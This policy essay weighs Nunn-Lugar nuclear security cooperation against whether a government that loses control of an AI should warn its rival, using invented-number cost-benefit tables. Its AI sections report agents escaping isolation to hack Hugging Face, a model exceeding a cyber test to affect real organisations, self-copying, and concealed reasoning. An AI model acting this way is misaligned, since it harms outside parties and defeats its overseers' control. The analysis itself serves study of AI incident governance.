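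Security for nuclear material failed at times. Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey (2017), in *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation*, count about two dozen seizures of weapons-grade material over as many years, including cases in 2010 and 2011. They do not say how much of it was Russian. The seizure dates are also weak evidence of whether the American equipment was working, since uranium that police seized in 2011 could have left storage in 1993.

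A better test would compare thefts from buildings that received American equipment with thefts from similar buildings that did not. Nobody outside Russia has the records to do that. The physical changes are more persuasive. At the Mayak plutonium plant, the concrete blocks and seals would slow a thief, and the bar codes would help staff notice a missing container at the next count. The programme almost certainly made theft harder in the buildings it finished, but nobody knows how many thefts it prevented.

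### Whether disclosure paid Russia

The Russian Foreign Ministry put American spending in Russia at about $5 billion, according to von Twickel (2012). The aid was worth less than that to Russia, because much of the money went to American contractors and some bought things Russia didn't need. The lower risk of theft may have been worth more to Russia than the equipment. Chechen rebels plotted nuclear terrorism, according to Budjeryn and colleagues, and Russia was their obvious target.

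In return, Russia gave up information. Energy Department officials told GAO that their visits had shown them the state of Russian nuclear security. In 2019 the department complained to Congress that, without new contracts, it could not monitor that security directly. Most of what it had learned was about locks, guards and accounting. Russia had agreed to show these, but the details would also be useful to an attacker.

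Some Russian officials found the access humiliating. Dvorkin, the retired general, has little sympathy for them. He points out that officials also complained about American monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant, although the START treaty allowed both countries such monitoring and nobody in the United States seemed to feel humiliated. But START treated the two countries as equals, while Nunn-Lugar made Russia a recipient of American aid. Russian officials therefore had more reason to resent the access under Nunn-Lugar, even if it did no military harm.

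Russia also came to depend on American money for upkeep. The Energy Department had assumed that Russia would maintain the new cameras, locks and sensors, but Russian officials said they could not afford to. By February 2001 the department planned to spend $171 million on warranties, operating procedures and training. In 2007 GAO still considered the long-term upkeep uncertain. Its dependence did not stop Russia from ending most of the cooperation in 2014. Some of the people GAO consulted in 2020 thought Russia was funding security adequately, while others doubted that it had replaced the American money.

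The clearest sign that the United States exploited Russia's position is its use of the aid as leverage. In January 2002 the Bush administration refused to certify that Russia was complying with arms control agreements, which blocked new contracts for warhead security for eight months. Congress later allowed the president to waive the condition, and he did so in January 2003. Delaying protection for Russian warheads also made Americans less safe.

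Evidence of anything worse, such as a hidden sensor or a sabotaged warhead, is lacking. Harold Smith says Washington had ruled out using the programme to spy, and the complaints that Dvorkin and von Twickel report are about access and status. If Russian officials had discovered spying or sabotage, they would have had a good reason to publicise it in 2012 or 2014, when they were explaining why they wanted to end the cooperation.

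This evidence is limited because knowing the layout of a warhead depot would be most useful in a war between the two countries, which has not happened. Any American plans based on what visitors saw would also be secret. Still, exploitation of what they saw appears so far to have done much less damage than the Russian security services feared.

Russia's good result partly reflects its caution. It mostly opened places where the aid was valuable and it could tolerate exposing the secrets, and it kept Americans out of most of the weapons complex. Its experience suggests that selective disclosure benefited Russia, but it is much weaker evidence that Russia would have gained by opening the warhead assembly plants too.

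### Whether Russia exaggerated its problems

A government that receives money for its weaknesses has a reason to exaggerate them. Different parts of the Soviet government gave the Americans very different accounts. In October 1991 Viktor Mikhailov, then a deputy minister, visited Washington and said that destroying 15,000 warheads would require $2 billion for new storage buildings alone. He urged Congress to provide $400 million. The next month, the chief engineer of the Defence Ministry directorate that protected the warheads doubted that American help was necessary.

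Mikhailov and the engineer each had an interest in the answer he gave, since Mikhailov's ministry would have received the buildings and the engineer's directorate would have had to deal with the foreigners. Mikhailov's estimate was nearly four times the $550 million that the main plutonium store was later expected to cost. He may have inflated the figure or counted several buildings.

A similar dispute over chemical weapons took place in March 2003. The head of the Russian commission overseeing their destruction said that security was poor at the storage sites and that Russia needed more money to improve it. The Pentagon considered the existing security sufficient at the three nerve agent sites it was not helping, partly because the bombs and spray tanks there were too big to steal easily. GAO did not settle who was right but continued to recommend that the Pentagon reconsider.

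Most of the evidence suggests that Russia did not invent its weaknesses. Russia kept visitors away from most of the weapons complex and publicly insisted that its material was safe, whereas officials who wanted to exaggerate the weaknesses would have shown visitors the worst buildings. The internal letters of 1993 and 1995 also describe conditions that Blanton and Savranskaya consider worse than American analysts knew. The people who wrote those letters wanted money from their own government, so the letters are not neutral evidence, but they were not written to impress Americans.

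Russia could have exaggerated its poverty more easily than its security weaknesses, because an American engineer could see a hole in a fence but could not tell whether the government was unable to pay for repairs or preferred not to. Russian agencies valued the money. Dvorkin describes a proposal to put one organisation in charge of each project, as Ukraine had successfully done with a single deputy defence minister. It failed because none of the Russian agencies wanted to lose a source of funds.

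### Whether helping paid the United States

Some members of Congress thought the aid was paying for Russia's new weapons. "If we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money," Representative Solomon said in the debate over the 1997 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the aid had helped Russia pay for modern weapons and the war in Chechnya.

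Critics objected that the aid freed Russian money for other uses. Supporters replied that Russia would not have paid for the work itself, in which case the aid freed no money, however much it cost. This was a better reply than their other argument, that Russia received equipment and services rather than cash, because aid in kind can also free money. If Russia would have spent $20 million on a fence and the Americans supply one, Russia has $20 million to spend on something else.

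The objection is therefore weakest for the security work, on which Smith thought the Kremlin would not spend its own money. It is stronger for missile destruction, which Russia had begun before much American help arrived. Clinton administration officials did not dispute that Russia could probably have met its treaty obligations alone, but they argued that the aid made the work faster and safer.

Dvorkin rebuts the Russian accusation that Nunn-Lugar was a scheme to disarm Russia by saying that the programme destroyed only missiles nearing the end of their extended lives. But this also suggests that Americans were paying to scrap missiles that Russia would soon have retired. Cato made a similar objection, that the programme freed Russian money, but it also said that the programme had done very little so far. If so, the programme can hardly have freed much.

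The complaint that Russia did not pay its share is better documented. In 1992 Russia asked for help with a store at Mayak for plutonium from dismantled warheads, and the Pentagon agreed to pay half the estimated cost, up to $275 million. GAO told Congress in March 2003 that Russia had not provided its half and that, as of January, the United States planned to spend $385 million on a smaller store. That was 40 per cent more than the original US limit. GAO also did not know whether Russia could pay the running costs of more than $10 million a year.

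The United States had weakened its bargaining position by making its fear of loose plutonium so plain. Russia could expect the Americans to cover at least part of its share of the cost rather than abandon the storage facility. There is no proof that Russian officials planned this, and their budget problems alone may explain it. Congress did try to protect itself elsewhere by barring the use of 1998 funds for some missile destruction until Russia agreed to share the cost.

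Some of what the Americans built went unused. The Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on a plant to destroy liquid rocket fuel, but Russia used the fuel in its space programme and left the plant idle. Older security equipment also wore out, and some early cameras and monitors were obsolete by the time cooperation ended.

Washington stopped most help to operational warhead sites in January 2003 because a few projects might have strengthened Russia's nuclear forces directly. Energy Department officials had believed that better security at these sites would not make the forces more capable, and GAO took no position. The restriction may have kept the United States from strengthening a rival, but it also left gaps in security. Only eight of the 33 navy sites where the department had worked had received the full set of improvements, including protection against insiders.

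Despite this waste, the programme would have been worthwhile even if it reduced the danger only slightly. Dvorkin cites an official American total of $8.79 billion for Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus between 1991 and 2012. If a nuclear explosion in an American city would cost $1 trillion, an invented figure, the whole programme would have paid for itself by lowering the chance of one by about 0.9 percentage points. The Energy Department's spending on Russian material would have required a reduction of only a little over 0.1 points.

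Nobody can show that the programme achieved either reduction, but both seem plausible given how poor security was in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration said the promise of aid also helped the United States persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up their weapons, even though the Pentagon had spent little of the money by then.

### The gains and losses together

In the table, "documented" means officials, auditors or records directly support the entry. "Inferred" means the entry depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise or what a government did in secret.

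| Side | Gain or loss | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Gain | About $5 billion in American spending | Documented, though its value to Russia is uncertain |
| Russia | Gain | Better locks, fences and accounting at many sites | Documented up to 2014 |
| Russia | Gain | Lower risk of theft and accidents | Inferred |
| Russia | Loss | American knowledge of its sites and guards | Documented |
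| Russia | Loss | Reliance on American money for upkeep | Documented for the early 2000s |
| Russia | Loss | Resentment at being an aid recipient | Documented |
| Russia | Loss | American use of aid as leverage | Documented for 2002 |
| Russia | Loss | Secret military use of what visitors saw | Inferred, with no public evidence |
| United States | Gain | Destruction of missiles and submarines | Documented, though Russia might have scrapped many anyway |
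| United States | Gain | Knowledge of Russian nuclear security | Documented up to 2014 |
| United States | Gain | Lower risk of nuclear terrorism | Inferred |
| United States | Loss | $8.79 billion across four countries | Documented |
| United States | Loss | Unpaid Russian shares and idle equipment | Documented |
| United States | Loss | Russian money freed for new weapons | Inferred |
| United States | Loss | Stronger Russian forces at operational sites | Inferred |

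## Whether a state losing control of an AI would gain by telling a rival

Russia could choose which buildings to open, and the visiting American engineers already knew how to build a good fence. A government losing control of an AI system might have neither advantage. It could still use the same decision rule, but several terms might have very different values, and some could change within days.

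Loss of control here means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The operator might be an army or a ministry, but private companies own most of the leading systems. Unlike uranium, an AI system can act by itself. Weak oversight of a powerful system could therefore make the system itself a threat, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) points out.

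### What the evidence of 2026 supports

Several AI systems temporarily escaped their operators' control in 2026, without catastrophic results. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes how the agents coordinated the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 700 agents apart from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

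Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The institute deliberately allowed internet access, and the test ran without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

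Researchers disagree about how worrying these incidents are. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Many AI safety researchers expect such incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents get better at concealing their reasoning.

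The chance of something much worse is harder to judge. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They said the company's report was "far from adequate" to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

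The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that their abilities could change suddenly as they grow.

This is fairly reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about later ones, because developers are working to remove the limits on ability that made the July models safe. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk through automated AI research, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

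Some people in the industry are more alarmed. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and that the company's chief executive warned that AI could take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to hurt other people. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that such disagreements are hard to settle because there is no accepted method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is reasonable to expect more small incidents, but nobody has a dependable estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

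### How the AI case compares with Russia's

American officials feared loose uranium because a thief could carry it to an American city. An AI system that can copy itself between computers could reach another country without anyone carrying it there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state. But whether the danger is shared depends on the system getting out. A system that deceives the engineers at one company is mainly that company's problem until it spreads or someone copies it.

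The rival also has to believe in the danger. In 1992, nobody in Washington doubted that a nuclear bomb would work, but policymakers disagree about how dangerous AI is. The Federation of American Scientists describes three common views among them: that AI is overhyped, that it is powerful but manageable, and that it may become autonomous and escape human control. A government that held the first view would have little reason to help and might wonder about the warning's real purpose.

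Rivals already know about the general problem. In September 2026 the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported that American models had attacked digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico, and that their developers had been slow to find out (*США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ*, 2026). But sometimes even the developer doesn't know about a particular incident. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and identified three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Staff found a fourth case, from January, only in August, while collecting records to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

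For about seven months, no government could have disclosed the January incident. Moscow likewise could not have disclosed uranium stocks that it did not know it owned.

Private ownership of AI adds another delay. Russian ministries ran the nuclear sites, so Moscow could at least order them to report. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who campaign against building superhuman AI, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and that the company did not give a public account until the end of July. A government that relied on public statements would have found out about two months late.

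A company may also play down what happened, as a Russian site commander had reason to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, but the company later retreated from the letter. If Washington had passed the first explanation on to Beijing, it would have had to issue a correction, and Beijing would have had less reason to believe its next warning.

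Nunn-Lugar moved far too slowly for an AI emergency. The Pentagon spent about five years negotiating who could look at fences around warhead stores, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted days. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI systems taking over AI research, where even a tenfold increase in speed would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that pace, a government would have no time to make a minor disclosure, see how its rival behaved, and then risk a larger one.

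American specialists could help Russia because locks, seals and alarms were familiar technology. Controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, as Kapoor and Narayanan stress, and more capable agents will need better methods than those that would have protected Hugging Face. A rival could still help on its own territory, for example by disconnecting infected computers or repairing the software that the AI was attacking. But if the AI was still inside one company, foreign engineers could probably contribute little without studying it closely.

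The last difficulty is checking the claim. An engineer can see a hole in a fence, but an AI's behaviour is harder to verify. Companies publish results from behavioural tests of their models, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to pass. If METR could not be confident of detecting a higher risk after reading Anthropic's internal report, a foreign ministry would learn even less from a short message.

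A neutral evaluator might help, but it would need access in both countries. METR's first pilot assessment, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, included only American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### What an AI failure gives away

The two cases differ most in how much a weakness reveals about the technology itself. By 1991 the United States had been making nuclear weapons for 46 years. American visitors who found out that a Russian institute kept uranium behind a poor lock learned how someone might steal it, but nothing about how to build a bomb. Russia did have design secrets, but the two sides mostly kept them out of the discussion.

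It is much harder to disclose an AI failure without also revealing what the system can do. Suppose a government tells its rival that an AI has found an unknown flaw in banking software and used it to break into twenty banks' networks overnight. The rival now knows that such a system exists and roughly how good it is at hacking. If the rival had thought one was years away, it may put more money into its own project. Explaining why the AI misbehaved could reveal even more, such as how the developer trained it.

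Anthropic has already faced a version of this problem with an outside evaluator. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at the company, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it. A government would have at least as much reason to worry about a military rival as Anthropic had to worry about competitors.

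That study was about ability rather than a failure, and Anthropic removed nothing from the October review of misalignment. Some safety information can therefore be shared without giving much away. But the October reviewers accepted that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. To convince a rival that an AI had become dangerous, a government would probably have to share evidence that those limits no longer held, which is the evidence it would most want to keep secret.

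Inspections would have the same problem. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on the race to build AI that matches people at most tasks, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are too closely mixed for ordinary arms control. Monitors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. This is a particularly severe form of the trade-off that Vaynman and Andrew Coe described for weapons inspections.

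A government could try to filter out whatever the rival does not need, as engineers did for the joint nuclear test of 1988. If an AI is attacking a rival's computers, the rival needs to know which computers and software are at risk, but not how the developer trained the AI. Filtering works less well for an AI that is still confined, because the information that would help outsiders correct it is largely about how it works.

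### Three invented cases

The table applies the decision rule to three situations. Under this rule, a government should disclose if it would gain more than it would lose. All the numbers are again invented.

In the first case, an AI has spread through networks in both countries. In the second, an AI is misbehaving but has not spread beyond one company. In the third, a secret state project is close to a decisive lead, meaning one large enough to dominate the rival, but its staff are no longer sure they can control the AI.

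| Term | Meaning | AI spreading in both countries | System confined to one company | Secret project near a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Chance of disaster without help | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| p₁ | Chance of disaster with help | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| L | Cost of the disaster | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A | Value of other benefits | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| q | Chance the rival already knows | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
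| e | Chance the rival exploits the news | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| X | Damage from exploitation | 60 | 20 | 150 |
| R | Cost in standing | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| **Gain** | (p₀ − p₁)L + A | **15** | **1** | **5** |
| **Cost** | (1 − q)eX + R | **8** | **4.8** | **77** |

The government should disclose in the first case, for a net gain of 7. The rival's help matters a lot because it controls half of the affected computers. The rival can see that something is wrong in its own networks, but q is only 0.5 because it may not know where the AI came from. It is also unlikely to exploit the news while it is fighting the same AI. The answer would change if the chance of exploitation were above one in three, or if help lowered the chance of disaster only to 0.23.

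In the second case, full disclosure does more harm than good. The company can probably deal with the system by itself, and a detailed account would reveal the system's abilities to the rival. A general warning could still be worthwhile. Developers in both countries may use similar methods, so the rival's systems could have the same fault, and the discloser would be safer if the rival fixed it. Suppose this benefit is worth 1.5. Because the warning leaves out the details, suppose also that the damage from exploitation falls to 2 and the loss of standing to 0.5. The expected harm is then about 0.8, which is less than the benefit, so the government should send the warning. Nunn-Lugar offered no close equivalent, since the benefit of better locks at Mayak did not depend on the United States having the same weakness.

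The third case favours silence, since even help that removed the danger completely would be worth only 20, against a loss of 77. But two of the numbers are doubtful. X, the damage of 150, consists mostly of the government's lost lead, and a government that cannot control its AI does not really have that lead. If the lead is worth nothing, X might be only 50. And if the disaster could destroy both countries, 100 is much too low a figure for its harm, and 1,000 might be more realistic.

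| Assumption about the secret project | Gain | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5 | 77 | Conceal |
| The lead is worthless, so X is 50 | 5 | 29 | Conceal |
| The disaster costs 1,000 | 50 | 77 | Conceal |
| Both changes | 50 | 29 | Disclose |

It takes both changes together to reverse the answer. Officials who agree about every fact could therefore still disagree about whether to tell the rival, because some expect to regain control and others do not. The officials who ran the project would probably expect to regain it.

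The project's leaders could also shut the system down and tell nobody, an option the rule leaves out. A successful shutdown would remove the danger without alerting the rival. Disclosure becomes more attractive when a secret shutdown would fail, or when the government is afraid to stop because it thinks the rival is close behind.

### The argument for concealment

The argument for not telling a rival is that it might attack, steal the model, race ahead, or mistake the warning for a trick.

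The best-known reason to fear an attack comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that seems likely to win sole dominance. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training to physical damage to data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that rivals have reason to act whether or not the developers keep control of the AI, because a controlled superintelligence could be used to dominate them and an uncontrolled one could destroy them.

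If so, admitting to a loss of control would not calm the rival as admitting to loose uranium could. Bombing a uranium store might scatter the material or leave it unguarded, so the shared hazard gave Washington a reason to hold back. But a rival might end the hazard from a dangerous AI by bombing the only data centre that holds it. An attack would make much less sense once copies had spread, which is another reason e is low in the first case and high in the third.

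The replies to this fear are only partly convincing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. If so, a rival would have less to fear from losing the race, and the risk of nuclear retaliation would make bombing data centres extremely dangerous. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, and that a victim may not be able to prove who carried out a cyberattack or covert sabotage. Fearon's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that a rival would bomb data centres than to doubt that it would secretly interfere with a training run.

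The historical examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give are also mixed. They mention Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries built nuclear weapons.

Secrecy can also provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend some transparency into data centres to keep the standoff stable, and Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about a rival's progress is the main source of danger. A government might lower the risk by announcing the problem and visibly stopping the project at the same time, which would remove one of the rival's two reasons to attack. The rival might still worry about a second site.

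Theft is a more serious danger with AI than with nuclear designs, because someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has most of the finished product. A rival could learn from a warning that the model is worth stealing. But the stolen copy would have the same fault, and a cautious rival would not want an AI that its own makers could not control, although a confident one might think it could do better. The rival may also have been trying to steal the model before the warning. The government can reduce the risk by securing the weights before it warns the rival, if it has time.

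The fear that the rival will race ahead is harder to answer. A government that discloses a failure and stops work gives its rival time to catch up. It can argue that the rival faces the same danger and should learn from the failure. Some evidence suggests that developers respond to such incidents. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training in 2026 to improve safety. But both companies had suffered incidents themselves. It is much less clear that a government would slow down because of an accident in another country, particularly if it blamed that country's carelessness.

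Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to weaken caution. In 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a risk of about three in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 per cent rather than fall behind. If they are right, a warning would slow a rival only if it was frightening enough to outweigh the fear of falling behind, and such a warning would probably have to reveal a lot about the AI.

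The rival may also think the warning is a trick to get it to shut down its own systems, to excuse a planned cyberattack, or to exaggerate how advanced the discloser's AI is. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to using one.

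In the first case, disbelief could make the warning not worth giving. Suppose the rival has an even chance of dismissing the warning, and a dismissed warning brings no help. The expected gain falls from 15 to 7.5, just below the loss of 8 from giving it. The government could make the warning more believable by including facts the rival can check, such as which of the rival's computers the AI has entered. It could also take steps that would be foolish if the warning were false, such as shutting down valuable systems of its own. A confined AI leaves no traces in the rival's networks, so the government could offer only the second kind of proof.

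### When silence looks like an attack

If the AI is already acting abroad, silence leaves the government worse off, contrary to the assumption behind all four fears. If an American AI broke into a Chinese power company, the break-in would look very much like a cyberattack by the American government. Chinese investigators might trace it to American servers and see the level of skill they would expect from an intelligence agency. They would have little reason to guess that nobody had ordered it.

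If a state lost control of an AI, the American government might mistake the AI's actions for an attack by that state. American officials were unlikely to make that mistake when a Russian nuclear site lost uranium, so the original decision rule didn't need a term for this risk. For AI, the gain from disclosure should also include how much it reduces the chance of mistaken retaliation, multiplied by the damage that retaliation would do.

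Suppose that in the first case there is a 6 per cent chance that the rival will retaliate by mistake if it hears nothing, and a 2 per cent chance if it is warned. If retaliation would mean a loss of 150, the warning is worth another 6, which raises the net gain from 7 to 13. If there is an even chance that the rival will dismiss the warning, both benefits halve, but the total gain is 10.5, still more than the 8 the state loses by sending it. Reducing the risk of a mistaken war can therefore justify a warning that the prospect of help alone would not.

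A government that loses control of an AI is more believable if it warns the rival before the rival finds the damage, because a real attacker would seldom draw attention to an attack that was still working. The warning could still be a bluff, especially if the attacker expected discovery within hours. Waiting until the rival complains would let the government avoid admitting to incidents the rival never notices, but its explanation would then be much easier to dismiss, because a government that had ordered the attack would tell the same story.

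The right answer can therefore also change during a single emergency. While the secret project's AI in the third case stays inside its data centre, the rival has nothing to mistake for an attack. If the AI gets out and reaches the rival's networks, the first case applies and the government should disclose. By then it may have hidden the problem for weeks, and the rival will ask when the government first knew.

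## What would have to be in place before an AI emergency

Disclosure worked for Russia because its government knew of the problem and could reach Washington, its scientists knew their American counterparts, it could receive much of the help without revealing weapon secrets, and enough officials thought the risk of exploitation was worth taking.

By late 2026 the United States and China had only some of these conditions in place for AI. They had agreed to set up a channel for warnings, and some of their scientists knew each other. But under American law, days or weeks could pass before Washington learned of a failure, and neither government had publicly promised not to exploit what the other disclosed.

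### How a government would find out

Several laws now require companies to report serious incidents, but their deadlines range from an hour to 15 days.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office | 72 hours |
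| The EU's AI Act, with its 2025 code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Cyberspace regulators or the police | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

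The New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The European deadlines come from a voluntary code. A developer that hasn't signed it must still report "without undue delay", but can dispute how soon that is.

The rules also differ in what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so unless the deception clause applied, OpenAI might have had nothing to report in California. Under the European code, a company would have five days to report that a model had copied its own weights out of the company, even if nobody was hurt. European regulators could learn that an American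 system had escaped before any American government did.

Every deadline for developers starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. A shorter deadline would not have exposed Anthropic's January incident sooner, because the company did not find it until August. But the deadline could matter a great deal once a company notices an incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has entered 100 computers when its developer notices, and that this number doubles every six hours. It would reach about 160 after four hours and about 410,000 after 72 hours, and the AI would run out of suitable computers long before 15 days had passed.

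*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reports that a tiny malicious program infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. A large AI model would probably spread more slowly, because it would take longer to copy and needs powerful machines to run.

The Chinese rules instead require the operator of the damaged network to report, whatever caused the damage. If an American AI broke into a Chinese power company and did enough harm, Beijing could know within hours, while the American developer might still have two weeks to tell California. Chinese officials could then ask Washington to explain an attack that nobody there had heard of, and they would find an honest denial hard to believe.

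None of these laws requires anyone to warn a foreign rival. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to the federal government but does not require it to. Washington could close part of this gap by requiring developers to send it a short preliminary report within hours, before they know the cause. Such reports would often be wrong, but an official who received one could at least ask questions.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

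At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, just after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News 2026, *Bessent*). The negotiators kept US chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), which probably made it easier to agree.

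The American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI". This stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two terms mean the same thing in these statements, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. An official who read the word that way might think the channel did not cover an ordinary hacking agent. American and Russian weapons scientists thought it useful to write a glossary for much the same reason.

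China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under US-China economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives the dialogue senior sponsors who already meet often. But it could also make the dialogue depend on the outcome of a tariff dispute, and trade negotiators are not the people who would have to interpret a technical warning in an emergency.

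In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

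Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention that agreement, but reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate about AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

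The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) shows what a more complete arrangement might contain. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The state that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. An AI version could name the events that require a warning, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers. It could also oblige the developer's government to shut down every copy it can reach.

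### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026).

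The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so a G20 compact could commit all three to disclose incidents. It could also lower R, the loss of standing, because a government admits less by reporting under a shared requirement than by volunteering. Russian officials resented Nunn-Lugar partly because only one side received help.

But a government would have good reason to tell the whole G20 less than it would tell one rival, because more recipients mean more chances of a leak and some members could do little to help. It could warn the whole G20 that a common training method has a dangerous fault, but it should send a list of the computers that an AI has entered directly to the governments that can disconnect them. The compact is still a proposal, and its usefulness in emergencies will depend on whether "disclosure of incidents" comes with a deadline.

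### Experts who know each other

American and Chinese AI scientists have more contact than their nuclear counterparts had in the early 1990s. Since 2023, prominent researchers from China and the West have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Governments could use that limit as a starting point for an alert threshold.

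The nuclear specialists have begun to discuss AI too. The unofficial meeting that NTI helped organise outside Beijing in July 2026 covered using AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites. The subject is modest, but discussing it brings together people from both countries who already have practice discussing security without revealing secrets.

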